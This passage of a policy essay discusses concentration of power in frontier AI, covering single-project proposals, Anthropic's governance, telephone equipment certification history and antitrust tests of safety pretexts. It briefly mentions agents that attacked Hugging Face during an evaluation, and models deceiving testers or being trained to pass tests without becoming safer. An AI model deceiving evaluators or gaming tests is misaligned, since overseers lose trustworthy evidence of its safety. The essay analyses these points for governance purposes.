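*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so its concern about concentrated power is unsurprising, but the analysis is useful because it considers what reactions each supposed benefit of a single project might provoke.

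Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the race among them. But competition gives companies reasons to expose flaws in each other's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals. Regulation might also restrain the worst of the race without a merger.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause when the systems became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model weights, or obstructing the supply of chips from Taiwan. Governments that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

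A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them with, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks earlier. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined would have been, it could have more buildings and staff to protect.

Forethought was most confident about a single project's effect on power. Such a project would have no Western competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, little commercial pressure to sell its best systems, and closer ties to the US government. Its founders could require it to let private companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. But its leaders could more easily abandon those rules later, because the project could survive without following them, whereas a company with competitors has to sell access to survive.

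Forethought called the overall effect "very unclear", but its best guess was that one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It said this guess could be wrong if, for example, governments failed to regulate the race or could secure only one project. It also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer one project.

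Two years later, part of the argument against a single project looks weaker. Congress has not passed a law to restrain the race, and heads of leading companies have publicly called for a joint slowdown. Forethought also expected competition to push companies to sell their most advanced systems, but the models that Mills described suggest that several competitors may withhold theirs at once. Competition still has some effect, since open models follow within months. None of this answers Forethought's question about what would make a single project obey its own rules once it had enormous power.

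An international project might guard against abuse of power better than an American one, because several governments could watch each other. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses the pros and cons of such a project and how best to design one. But governments that share control can also block each other's safety measures, and they would still have to persuade China to join or accept being left behind.

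### Dispersal as a check on error and abuse

Opponents of central control argue that it creates the danger it is meant to prevent. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard reasons that a general-purpose model can always do harm, so a rule that requires models to be safe ends up limiting the public to a narrow service while the company's own staff keep the full model. He expects people who want power to then try to steal the model, join the company or take over the body that licenses it. Howard wants governments to regulate dangerous uses instead, for instance by requiring disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

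Some of Howard's supporting claims have not held up well. He thought limits on computing power would be unenforceable because gamers could pool their machines to train models, but developers still train frontier models in large data centres that are hard to hide. He also argued that only using a model can do harm, not developing one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being used only in their developer's own evaluation, so a rule covering only products would have missed them. His main point, that full access gives insiders an advantage, has become stronger as the internal models have improved.

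Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, responded to the Fable 5 dispute in 2026 with *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepted that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he rejected openness at all costs. But he objected to a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a few companies' approval to do advanced work. In his view, medicine and aviation became safer because many qualified people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposed a research commons with its own frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies.

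The Fable 5 episode supports the claim about mistakes. Outside researchers got the hidden limits changed, but only because Anthropic had disclosed them, so criticism works best when people can examine a system for themselves. A research commons would help them do that. It would be a weaker check on deliberate abuse. Konwinski concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest companies, so its scientists might discover a plot but have no comparable system with which to resist it.

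Chatham House notes that Bostrom himself, in a 2017 analysis, expected openness to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. The two positions are compatible if the effect of openness depends on the technology, since people can repair software much faster than they can develop a vaccine. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that refusing dangerous biology requests hurts defenders less than refusing hacking requests does. This favours tight control of a few biological abilities and wide access to most others, provided developers can separate them.

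### Who could stop the present holders?

In October 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, filed a plan to go public that divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of independent trustees. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' votes come from a single share with no economic value. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. A second special share lets the trust elect most of the board.

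| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elect and remove most directors, who can replace the chief executive | Run the company itself |
| The seven co-founders | Elect three directors and decide most shareholder votes | Choose the trust's directors |
| Employees | Settle a dispute over one of the trust's directors | Start such a vote themselves, on the published account |
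| Public shareholders | Sell their shares | Outvote the founders when a majority of them agree |

The seven founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up roughly 10% of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figures. If they give away the 80% they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still control the special share. They lose control of it only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the special share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

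The trust might not control a majority of the board in a serious dispute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders choose three. But the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the decision to a vote of employees. That could leave the trust with outright control of only three seats, the same number as the founders. Employees, many of whom would probably have money at stake in the result, would decide the seventh.

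This structure can protect a cautious decision from investors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' extra votes as insulation from outside shareholder pressure, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit company lets directors put AI safety ahead of profit without losing a lawsuit. The same insulation would also protect a reckless decision by the founders. In June, before the filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. If such a clause still applies and the supermajority is measured in votes, nobody can now use it without the founders' votes.

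Removing directors also takes time and depends on what the trustees know. The trustees include a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist. They are qualified to question the company's plans but would not find a hidden loyalty by reading board papers. Staff pressure can also undo a board's decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

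Government review can stop a company from releasing a model, as the June order did. It could also uncover dangerous abilities if officials tested models before companies used them internally, as the SAFE AI Act draft would require. But it offers little protection if officials themselves misuse the system. In that case, an independent court or a developer willing to refuse would matter more than another government test.

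Outside evaluators can publish what they find, but they can't halt a model unless a law or contract lets them. Their access is often short or unclear. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's survey of public information, found that many developers had not disclosed how long evaluators had access to a model, and that the version tested could differ from the one released. Evaluators may never get to test a model that a company keeps in-house.

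Employees are still the most likely to notice misuse of an internal model, and the accounts in Mills's report came partly from them. This is why METR recommended much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Such protection works only while people do enough of the work to see what is happening, and companies are already handing much of that work to the models.

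## Ways to keep the safeguard without a single controller

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the American long-distance telephone network and provided local service in areas with over 80% of the country's telephones. It rented equipment to its customers, banned them from attaching anyone else's, and could cut off those who disobeyed. AT&T justified the ban on safety grounds, arguing that telephones send electrical signals into a shared network, so a faulty one could injure a repair worker or spoil other people's calls. Over almost thirty years, a public test replaced the company's permission, and Americans can now buy telephones in ordinary shops while the network remains protected.

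### From a ban to a published test

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) shows that its maker brought the case in December 1948, after AT&T's warnings had led some distributors to drop the product, and not AT&T, as popular histories say. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, held hearings in 1950 and gave its final decision in December 1955. It accepted that the cup did not damage the network but ruled for AT&T because the cup made speech a little harder to understand. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956. It noted that callers could muffle their voices in the same way by cupping a hand, and held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly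 detrimental".

AT&T then relaxed its rules as little as it could. It still banned the Carterfone, a device that linked a telephone to a two-way radio, and argued that a company responsible for the network needed absolute control over every part of it. The FCC rejected this argument in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), objecting that the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and bar equipment that caused actual harm.

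AT&T required a protective device between its network and any equipment customers bought elsewhere, instead of setting standards. It designed the device, installed it and charged the customer for it. The FCC let the requirement take effect without approving it, and commissioned a technical inquiry. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) confirmed that uncontrolled connection would be harmful, but concluded that either AT&T's device or a programme of standards and enforced certification could protect the network. The report's panel included an AT&T executive and a vice president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, which makes its acceptance of certification more convincing. The panel left the choice between the two methods to others because that choice depended on economics and the structure of the industry.

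AT&T's staff understood that requiring the device hindered competition. The Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983) quotes an internal task force that called the device "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier". Two Atlanta hotels had the same brand of switchboard, and AT&T required the device only at the one that had not leased its switchboard from AT&T. Litton, a competitor, said the device cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T and so effectively shut competitors out of the market for small office systems. A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith. The court upheld damages of about $92 million, which were then tripled as the law required.

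AT&T's defence had some merit. It said it had feared antitrust trouble if it set and enforced standards for its competitors' products, and many state regulators supported its device. State investigators had collected 1,523 cases of problems with customers' own equipment, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. But the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and the equipment telephone companies supplied.

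State regulators also had a financial reason to support AT&T, since they kept home telephone rates low by charging more for business equipment. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit pointed out that states could fund this subsidy in other ways, such as charging more for business lines.

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme known as Part 68. Makers could register a model by showing that it met published limits, and telephone companies then had to let customers connect it without AT&T's device. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) lists the four harms that the limits guarded against:

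- electrical hazards to telephone company staff
- damage to the company's equipment
- malfunctions in its billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the two people on the call.

The last item would have settled the Hush-A-Phone case, because the cup affected only the people on the call. The FCC extended the programme to office switchboards in 1976 and removed the last requirement for separate protective circuits in 1978.

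AT&T's share of switchboard sales fell from 100% in 1968 to 45% in 1980, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. Registration cannot explain all of that fall, because large customers had already been buying competitors' switchboards and paying for the device. In 2000 the FCC reported strong competition, lower prices and new products such as computer modems. In 2001 it handed most of the programme to private bodies, expecting no measurable increase in the possibility of harm. This was a regulator's judgment rather than a count of faults, but the FCC would have had little reason to loosen its control if registered telephones had been damaging the network.

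### Who writes, who tests and who profits

Under the ban and the device requirement, AT&T wrote the standard, decided whether equipment met it, and earned more when competitors' equipment failed. Part 68 took away AT&T's power to write the standard and to judge equipment against it.

| Arrangement | Who wrote the standard | Who tested against it | AT&T's power over competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
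| Ban, until 1968 | AT&T | Nobody, since AT&T refused all outside equipment | Complete |
| Protective device, from 1969 | AT&T | AT&T's device did the work of a test | It could raise their costs and delay installation |
| Registration, from the late 1970s | The FCC | The FCC | None over registered equipment |
| Private certification, since 2001 | Accredited standards bodies | Private certifiers or the maker | One voice among many in the standards bodies |

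A company that profits from refusals can misuse the job of writing the standard or the job of testing against it. If it writes the standard, it can choose a requirement that only its own products meet, so even an honest tester will exclude its competitors. If it does the testing, it can delay competitors by applying a fair standard slowly. Separating the two jobs also helps, because a tester who can rewrite the standard has the same discretion that the market hall's owner had over the word "adequate".

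The separation can be partial. The FCC based its first limits largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, because few other people had the expertise. Under the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), makers may declare that their own products comply. Makers will be tempted to be lenient with themselves, but an inspector can catch that after a product goes on sale. A gatekeeper will be tempted to be strict with its competitors, and that is harder to catch because nobody sees the products it kept off the market.

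Part 68 also covered the telephone companies' own equipment, although the FCC exempted most of what they already used. It gave customers a right to connect any registered product, so the companies could not invent further objections.

### Deciding who gets a restricted model

AI developers still do all three jobs when they reserve a model for chosen users. Anthropic's published tiers for security professionals are a step towards a common standard, but the company still writes and applies them.

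A separate body could certify a security firm once, and every developer would then have to admit it. The firm would no longer have to describe its unreleased products to a competitor, and someone other than the developer would decide who qualifies under Besanson's duty to admit everyone with a comparable need. This is still a proposal, similar to the shared host for models that Shevlane suggested.

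The comparison with telephones stops holding after certification, because a telephone that passes its test will usually go on meeting the standard, whereas a certified firm can hire a criminal or lose its password. The developer would still have to monitor use and be able to suspend an account at once, so it would keep part of its power. The certifier will also become too strict if the public blames it for every attack by a certified firm and nobody notices the defenders it wrongly refuses.

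### What outside researchers need

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) to find out what access researchers needed. They distinguished five kinds: getting answers from a model, training it further, inspecting its internals, changing them, and learning how the developer built it. Most tests of what models could do needed only answers, preferably after some further training. Researchers who wanted to explain a model's behavior often needed to inspect and change its internals. Some had dropped projects because they could not get access to suitable models.

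Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would show how likely the model was to choose each word, let researchers train the model further, and provide related models of different sizes as well as old versions. If a researcher finds that a model gives dangerous advice in 8% of trials and the developer replaces it the next week, other researchers need the old version to check the result or tell whether the replacement is better.

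AI developers already give outside researchers some access to their models, but they usually decide who gets the deeper access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators have decided since October 2025 which researchers may see a large online platform's internal data, though the platform can object on grounds such as security or trade secrets. The rule covers platforms and search engines, so it gives no general right to examine an AI model's internals. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from admitting only friendly researchers.

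Deeper access also makes theft and misuse easier. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommended strong security and limiting the most sensitive functions to sufficiently trusted researchers. Someone has to decide which researchers to trust, and the developer has the most to lose from an embarrassing finding.

### Publishing classifiers' mistakes

Two error rates would show how often Fable 5's classifiers were wrong, the share of harmless requests they block and the share of dangerous ones they miss. Neither can be worked out from the share of sessions in which the classifiers intervened. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 dangerous requests and 19,998 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. The classifier may still be worth having if those 95 requests could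 lead to deaths.

An outside tester could measure both rates with its own set of requests and publish them separately for fields such as biology and programming, because an average over all users would hide a classifier that blocks most biologists. The tester would have to keep the requests secret, or developers could prepare for them and attackers could study them. Publishing which kinds of attack most often succeed would also help attackers, so the tester might have to withhold those results until the developer had fixed the weakness.

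The rates need a baseline. The 1,523 problems in the telephone case sounded less alarming once the FCC compared customers' equipment with the telephone companies' own. Similarly, a classifier that misses 5% of dangerous requests provides less protection if attackers can get the same help from another model.

### Appeals that come in time

AT&T's device requirement stayed in force while the FCC investigated it. Litton left the market in early 1974, before the FCC found the requirement unnecessarily restrictive in 1975. In a market that changes quickly, the rules in force during an appeal can matter more than its outcome.

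A law could set different rules for cutting off AI customers depending on the developer's reason. A developer that cited danger could suspend an account at once, but would have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer within days. A developer that cited a commercial dispute would have to keep serving the customer for a fixed notice period, which would have given Windsurf time to find other suppliers when Anthropic cut it off. Developers would be tempted to describe commercial disputes as dangers, so the reviewer would need the power to restore access and award compensation.

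Existing appeals are weaker. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can appeal to an independent body when a platform removes a post or closes an account, but the platform doesn't have to follow the ruling. In the United States, a binding appeal against an AI developer would need a new law or a term in the contract.

Attackers would also appeal, and if the developer had to explain every refusal in detail, the explanations could help them get around the safeguards. The developer could instead give its reasons only to the reviewer, in confidence, but then an honest customer couldn't respond to them fully. No one could hear an appeal about every blocked request, so appeals are better suited to closed accounts and rejected applications. Measuring error rates is a better check on classifiers.

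### Keys that no one party holds

Chips with expiring licences would let whoever renews the licences switch off other people's computers. Sastry and colleagues discuss dividing this kind of control among several parties. Adi Shamir showed a way to do this in 1979, by splitting a secret key among $n$ holders so that any $k$ of them can use it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, uses a similar safeguard for its master key. At least three of the seven officers assigned to a site must take part to use the key there.

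If each holder has an independent probability $p$ of agreeing to misuse the key, the probability that enough of them do so is

$$P=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

If $p$ is 5%, the risk is 5% with one holder and about 0.12% with five holders, any three of whom can act together.

The right number of signatures depends on what the signatures authorize. If all five holders had to sign each renewal, any one of them could shut down the chips by refusing. If two signatures were enough, a shutdown would take four refusals. A low threshold protects owners from a shutdown but also makes it easier for corrupt holders to keep a smuggler's chips running.

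The formula applies only if the key holders are independent. Five agencies of one government are not independent, because the same president may be able to instruct all of them. Splitting the key is also useless if the chip's producer can install software that bypasses it. Shared keys would provide one of the procedural safeguards that Sastry and colleagues want for compute controls, but chips with split licences are still a proposal.

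### Restrictions that expire

A restriction on a model protects people less once anyone can download an equally capable one. A rule could therefore end a restriction after an open model has matched the restricted one for, say, three months. Open models are four to seven months behind on hacking, so under this rule a restriction that began in April 2026 would end between November 2026 and February 2027.

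American export rules already contain a similar idea. The Commerce Department can lift its control on a product if buyers can get enough of a comparable one from foreign suppliers, although the control can stay in place for national security reasons.

An automatic expiry date has a serious flaw, because the least careful developer could end everyone else's safeguards by publishing its weights. Several expiries could also add up to a lot of danger, even if each added little. Under a milder rule, the developer could keep the restriction after that date only if it showed an outside reviewer that the restriction still prevented harm. The comparison between models would have to measure the dangerous ability, not general ability.

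### Public computing power

Governments can also make researchers less dependent on gatekeepers by giving them publicly funded computing power. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot scheme in 2024 that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Even if it did nothing else, it would need about a year and a half to perform $10^{26}$ operations. It is well suited to testing open models and training smaller ones, but it is too slow to keep a public project at the frontier.

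Someone also has to decide who uses public computers. A ministry that allocates computing time can favour fashionable projects or refuse critics, so researchers need published criteria and more than one place to apply. Researchers would still depend on Nvidia for the chips.

### Slow tests and changing dangers

By 2000 the rules for telephones had themselves become an obstacle. Changing a technical limit required a federal rulemaking, and makers of some high-speed internet equipment needed waivers in the meantime. So the FCC replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles. Accredited standards bodies now write the details, a council with balanced membership publishes them, and the FCC handles unresolved disputes.

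AI law could divide the work in the same way, with legislators defining the harm and a technical body updating the test. The Centre for Future Generations considers formal international standards too slow for AI and wants government safety institutes to develop thresholds and testing methods in the meantime. But a body that can change its test every month has much of a gatekeeper's discretion, and a small developer may fail the test because the requirements changed while it was preparing. Advance notice of changes would help the developer, but the test would not cover newly discovered dangers during the notice period.

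Testers can also become dependent on the companies they test, which employ many of the experts. The FCC faced a similar shortage of expertise in the 1970s, but it could safely borrow AT&T's technical limits because anyone with the right instruments could check a voltage. No comparable instrument can measure how dangerous an AI model is.

Unlike telephones, AI models may also try to deceive their testers. A developer can train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer, and attackers look for whatever the test leaves out. Keeping the questions secret reduces this problem but makes it harder for a rejected developer to show that the tester was wrong. When a new danger appears suddenly, the developer will usually have to impose restrictions before any tester can act. A law could allow these emergency restrictions but end them after 30 days unless an outside reviewer confirmed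 them.

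## How to tell necessity from pretext

An outside reviewer who has to confirm or end an emergency restriction needs a way to judge it. Courts have long experience with such judgments, because companies that shut out competitors often say they did it to protect people. American and European judges ask similar questions about this defense but differ over who has to prove what, and that difference can decide a case when the evidence is thin.

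### The rule of reason

American courts judge most restraints on competition by the rule of reason. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018) sets out its three steps:

1. The challenger must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition, and through it consumers, in a defined market.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the company must show that the restraint also helps competition, for instance by making its product better.
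3. If the company succeeds, the challenger must show that a less restrictive measure could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

Most challengers never reach the second step. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, the Supreme Court cited a count in which 809 of 897 rule-of-reason rulings since 1977 had ended at the first step. American Express also won at that step. The US government and several states had persuaded a trial judge that its ban on steering customers towards other credit cards raised merchants' fees. The Supreme Court majority reasoned that a card network serves merchants and cardholders together, so higher fees on one side may pay for better rewards on the other. Because the plaintiffs had not shown that the whole transaction cost too much, American Express never had to justify the ban.

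Epic Games got further in its case against Apple. The App Store's operating margins had exceeded 75% for years, and there was evidence that a new competitor could bring commissions down. When Epic opened a store for PC games, the rival store Steam cut its commission from 30% to 20%.

At the second step Apple cited security and privacy. Epic and its supporters objected that these were social goals, which antitrust courts should ignore, as they had when engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding. Smith, writing for the Ninth Circuit in 2023, rejected the comparison. The engineers had agreed among themselves not to compete, but Apple had no such agreement with Google, and buyers who disliked the closed iPhone could choose Android. He counted security as a way of competing because customers wanted it. That reasoning suits protections that a company's own customers value, but it is less clear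 how it would apply to protections for strangers, such as a hospital attacked with an AI model it never bought.

Epic lost at the third step, and Apple kept its single store, because of a gap in Epic's evidence about licence fees. An alternative must be "virtually as effective" as the restriction and must not cost significantly more, and judges are not supposed to insist on the least restrictive measure. Epic proposed the Mac's system, which Smith thought would miss some disguised apps without human review. With human review it would clearly protect users as well as Apple's store did, but Epic had not shown how Apple would then collect payment for its technology. Epic's lawyer had told the trial judge only that Apple would probably find ways to profit.

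The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* calls this standard relatively onerous, noting that Apple already used the proposed system on its computers. The criticism is fair about payment but weaker about safety, because the Mac system had no human review. Burgin (2024), in *Epic Games Played by the Rule of Reason*, also argues for rebalancing the test. Smith agreed with Epic that the trial judge should have added a fourth step weighing the harm against the benefit, but thought the omission had not affected the result. Epic Games' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023) asked the Supreme Court to review the standards, and the Court declined in January 2024.

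### Kodak's three reasons

A company fails at the second step if its reason is a pretext. Kodak sold photocopiers and replacement parts. Independent companies repaired the machines for less than Kodak charged, and Kodak stopped selling them parts. When they sued, Kodak asked the courts to dismiss the case without a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (1992), after comparing each of Kodak's reasons for refusing to sell parts with what Kodak did elsewhere.

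Kodak said it was protecting quality, since customers would blame its machines for other people's bad repairs. But it sold parts to customers who repaired their own machines, and those customers were just as likely to blame Kodak for a botched job. Kodak also claimed that customers were shrewd enough to calculate a copier's lifetime cost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they could not tell a bad machine from a bad repair.

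Kodak's next reason was the cost of keeping parts in stock. That cost depends on how often machines break down, not on who repairs them. Kodak had also pressed other companies not to sell parts to the independents, which could not have reduced its own stock. Finally, Kodak complained that the independents were exploiting its investment. The Court answered that the independents had invested in repair, and that competition law exists partly to stop companies from forcing newcomers to enter two markets at once.

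The majority held that a jury could reasonably find Kodak's quality argument insincere, but it did not decide the question itself and acknowledged that Kodak's arguments might yet prove correct. A jury later found against the company. By the time the Ninth Circuit upheld most of that verdict in 1997, Kodak was also citing its patents, but they covered only 65 of the thousands of parts it had withheld.

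A rationale can also be partly pretextual, as Apple's was for its 30% commission. Smith therefore concluded that Epic's alternative had to pay Apple something but did not have to match what Apple earned. By the same logic, a developer that proves a danger of hacking can demand that any alternative protect against hacking, but not that it also protect the developer's lead in ordinary programming.

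### Objective justification in Europe

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. A competition authority or a claimant must first prove dominance and show that the conduct can shut out competitors. The company may then offer an objective justification. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, divide this into two defences. The company can argue that its conduct was objectively necessary, for instance for safety, or that it brings benefits that outweigh the harm. For the second defence, the benefits must be verifiable, consumers must receive a fair share of them, the conduct must be indispensable to achieving them, and effective competition must survive. Under either defence, the conduct must be proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim and goes no further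 than the aim requires.

The guidelines bind only the Commission, though they may influence national authorities and courts, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026). The Commission presumes that some practices, such as exclusive dealing, cause harm unless the company shows otherwise, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach* reports that the Commission relies on such presumptions less than it proposed in a 2024 draft.

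| Question | Who must prove it under the US rule of reason | Who must prove it under Article 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the restriction harm competition? | The challenger | The authority or claimant, sometimes with the help of a presumption |
| Does it bring a real benefit? | The company | The company |
| Would a milder measure work? | The challenger must show that it would | The company must show that it would not |

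If the evidence on whether a milder measure would be enough is evenly balanced, a company keeps its restriction in America but loses its defence in Europe. This accounts for much of the difference between Epic's loss to Apple in America and Rachael Kent's victory over Apple in Britain, where the law follows the European pattern and Apple had to prove necessity.

European judges have also considered whether a private company should police safety at all. Hilti, a nail gun maker, obstructed sales of its cartridges to people who wanted to use other companies' nails, which it said were dangerous. In 1991 the court that is now the EU's General Court noted that Britain had laws against dangerous products and officials to enforce them, and that Hilti had not asked those officials for a ruling. The court held that a dominant company's job does not include removing products from the market because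 it considers them unsafe. AI developers have a stronger case for policing safety themselves than Hilti had, because few public bodies can yet judge a frontier model, but that case will weaken if governments build the capacity.

Most AI developers may never have to give such a justification. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% market share. Besanson cites an estimate that Anthropic had 32% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. A court might reach a different result if it defined a narrower market, such as models that can find serious software flaws. Nvidia, which dominates the market for data-centre AI chips, would be much more likely to have to give a justification.

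### Weighing protection against power

Competition law considers only some of the harms a restriction can cause. In a 2022 judgment on Google's Android system, the EU's General Court connected people's choice of information sources with plurality in a democracy, but no antitrust court is set up to consider whether a company could intimidate a government. A reviewer with a broader mandate can compare restrictions directly.

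Let $E$ be the harm to expect without any restriction, $G$ the share of that harm a measure prevents, and $C$ the measure's cost in lost competition and concentrated power. The measure's net value is

$$EG - C$$

A stricter measure (1) is better than a milder one (2) only if the extra harm it prevents is worth more than its extra cost:

$$E(G_1 - G_2) > C_1 - C_2$$

The following figures are invented, with $E$ set at 100.

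| Measure | Share of harm prevented | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Closed gate with one gatekeeper | 80% | 25 | 55 |
| Open scheme with outside audits | 70% | 8 | 62 |
| The same scheme with weak audits | 50% | 8 | 42 |

The closed gate is far better than doing nothing, but the well-audited scheme is better still, because it costs 17 units less and prevents only 10 units less harm. If the audits are weak, the scheme prevents 30 units less harm than the gate, and the gate is better. The two are equally good when the scheme prevents 63% of the harm, so a reviewer who is undecided between them should spend most effort on finding out how well the audits work.

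A company could win an American case with the inferior measure here. Its gate does real good, and an alternative that stops 70% of the harm may not be "virtually as effective" as one that stops 80%. The fourth step would not change the result, because the gate's benefit of 80 easily outweighs its downside of 25. The gate is also necessary in the strict sense, since no milder measure prevents as much harm, so a restriction can be necessary and still be worse overall than a milder one.

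The result also depends on the size of the danger. If $E$ is 200, the gate is worth 135 and the audited scheme 132. The gate is the better choice once $E$ exceeds 170. Two people can therefore agree about how well each measure works and what its drawbacks are, yet choose differently because one fears a pandemic and the other a wave of fraud.

$G$ falls when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose some fraction of them can use an equally capable open model, and both measures stop only the rest.

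| Attackers with an open substitute | Net value of the closed gate | Net value of the audited scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 62 |
| Half | 15 | 27 |
| Three-quarters | −5 | 9.5 |
| All | −25 | −8 |

These figures hold $C$ constant, which is too harsh on both measures. Competitors can use the open model too, so they depend less on the gatekeeper and its power shrinks. But the gatekeeper may keep some of that power through long customer contracts or what it has learned about competitors' plans. A restriction does the most damage when the protection it provides fades faster than the power it created.

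Besanson's paper has a similar formula for social welfare under a restriction, but with a sign error. It adds $E(1-G)$, the harm that the restriction fails to prevent, to the market's welfare instead of subtracting it. As printed, the formula gives the closed gate −25 + 20 = −5, and a gate with the same market welfare that prevents nothing −25 + 100 = 75. With the sign corrected, the closed gate scores −45, a gain of 55 over the −100 without any gate, as in the first table. Besanson correctly concludes in the text that a restriction can be worthwhile when the danger is large and the restriction prevents much of it, which contradicts the printed formula.

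He also suggests that a positive $G$ marks a genuine safety measure and a $G$ near zero marks disguised foreclosure. A $G$ of zero is certainly damning, but a restriction that prevents 5% of the harm at a cost of 25 has a positive $G$ and is still a bad idea.

### Seven signs and how they mislead

Reviewers can rarely measure $E$, $G$ and $C$ this neatly, but they can often observe how a gatekeeper behaves. Seven kinds of behaviour are evidence of whether its safety rationale explains the restriction.

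A gatekeeper that follows its own rule probably thinks the protection is worth the trouble. But the rule may still hurt its rivals more, which was the worry about Google's plan to block third-party cookies. It can also be reasonable for a gatekeeper to exempt itself, because a company can screen its own staff more thoroughly than it can screen outsiders.

Treating rivals like everyone else is harder to fake. Kodak sold to customers who did their own repairs, and Apple did not warn people who were buying physical goods. Each company ignored a danger where it had no revenue to lose. The comparison fails if the two dangers are not alike. Identical treatment can also hurt some companies more than others, as when a small developer has to pay for the same audit as a large one.

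Published evidence lets outsiders check a claimed danger, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. But a company chooses which evidence to publish, and even an honest company may withhold details of a weakness that criminals could use.

The timing of a restriction can hint at its motive, as when Facebook cut off Vine's access to its platform on the day Vine launched. But danger and market power tend to grow together, so honest and dishonest restrictions often appear at the same stage. A company that acts only after a scandal may have been neglecting a real danger until then.

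AT&T's resistance to outside certification helped convince a jury that it was acting in bad faith. A gatekeeper that welcomes independent tests shows some confidence in its reasons, unless it has picked a friendly tester or allowed only a few days for testing. Refusal is weaker evidence of pretext when the test would expose model weights or customers' data.

An end date for a restriction, or a duty to give fresh reasons for continuing it, makes sense when the danger shrinks as defenders catch up. But gatekeepers can extend end dates, and a developer that does not know when its safeguards will be ready may be more honest if it names no date.

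The last sign is whether a restriction's scope matches the danger. The Commerce Department's June order did badly on this, though sometimes only a broad rule works. A narrow scope can also mislead, because a rule aimed only at competitors would affect as little traffic as Anthropic's limits on AI research help did.

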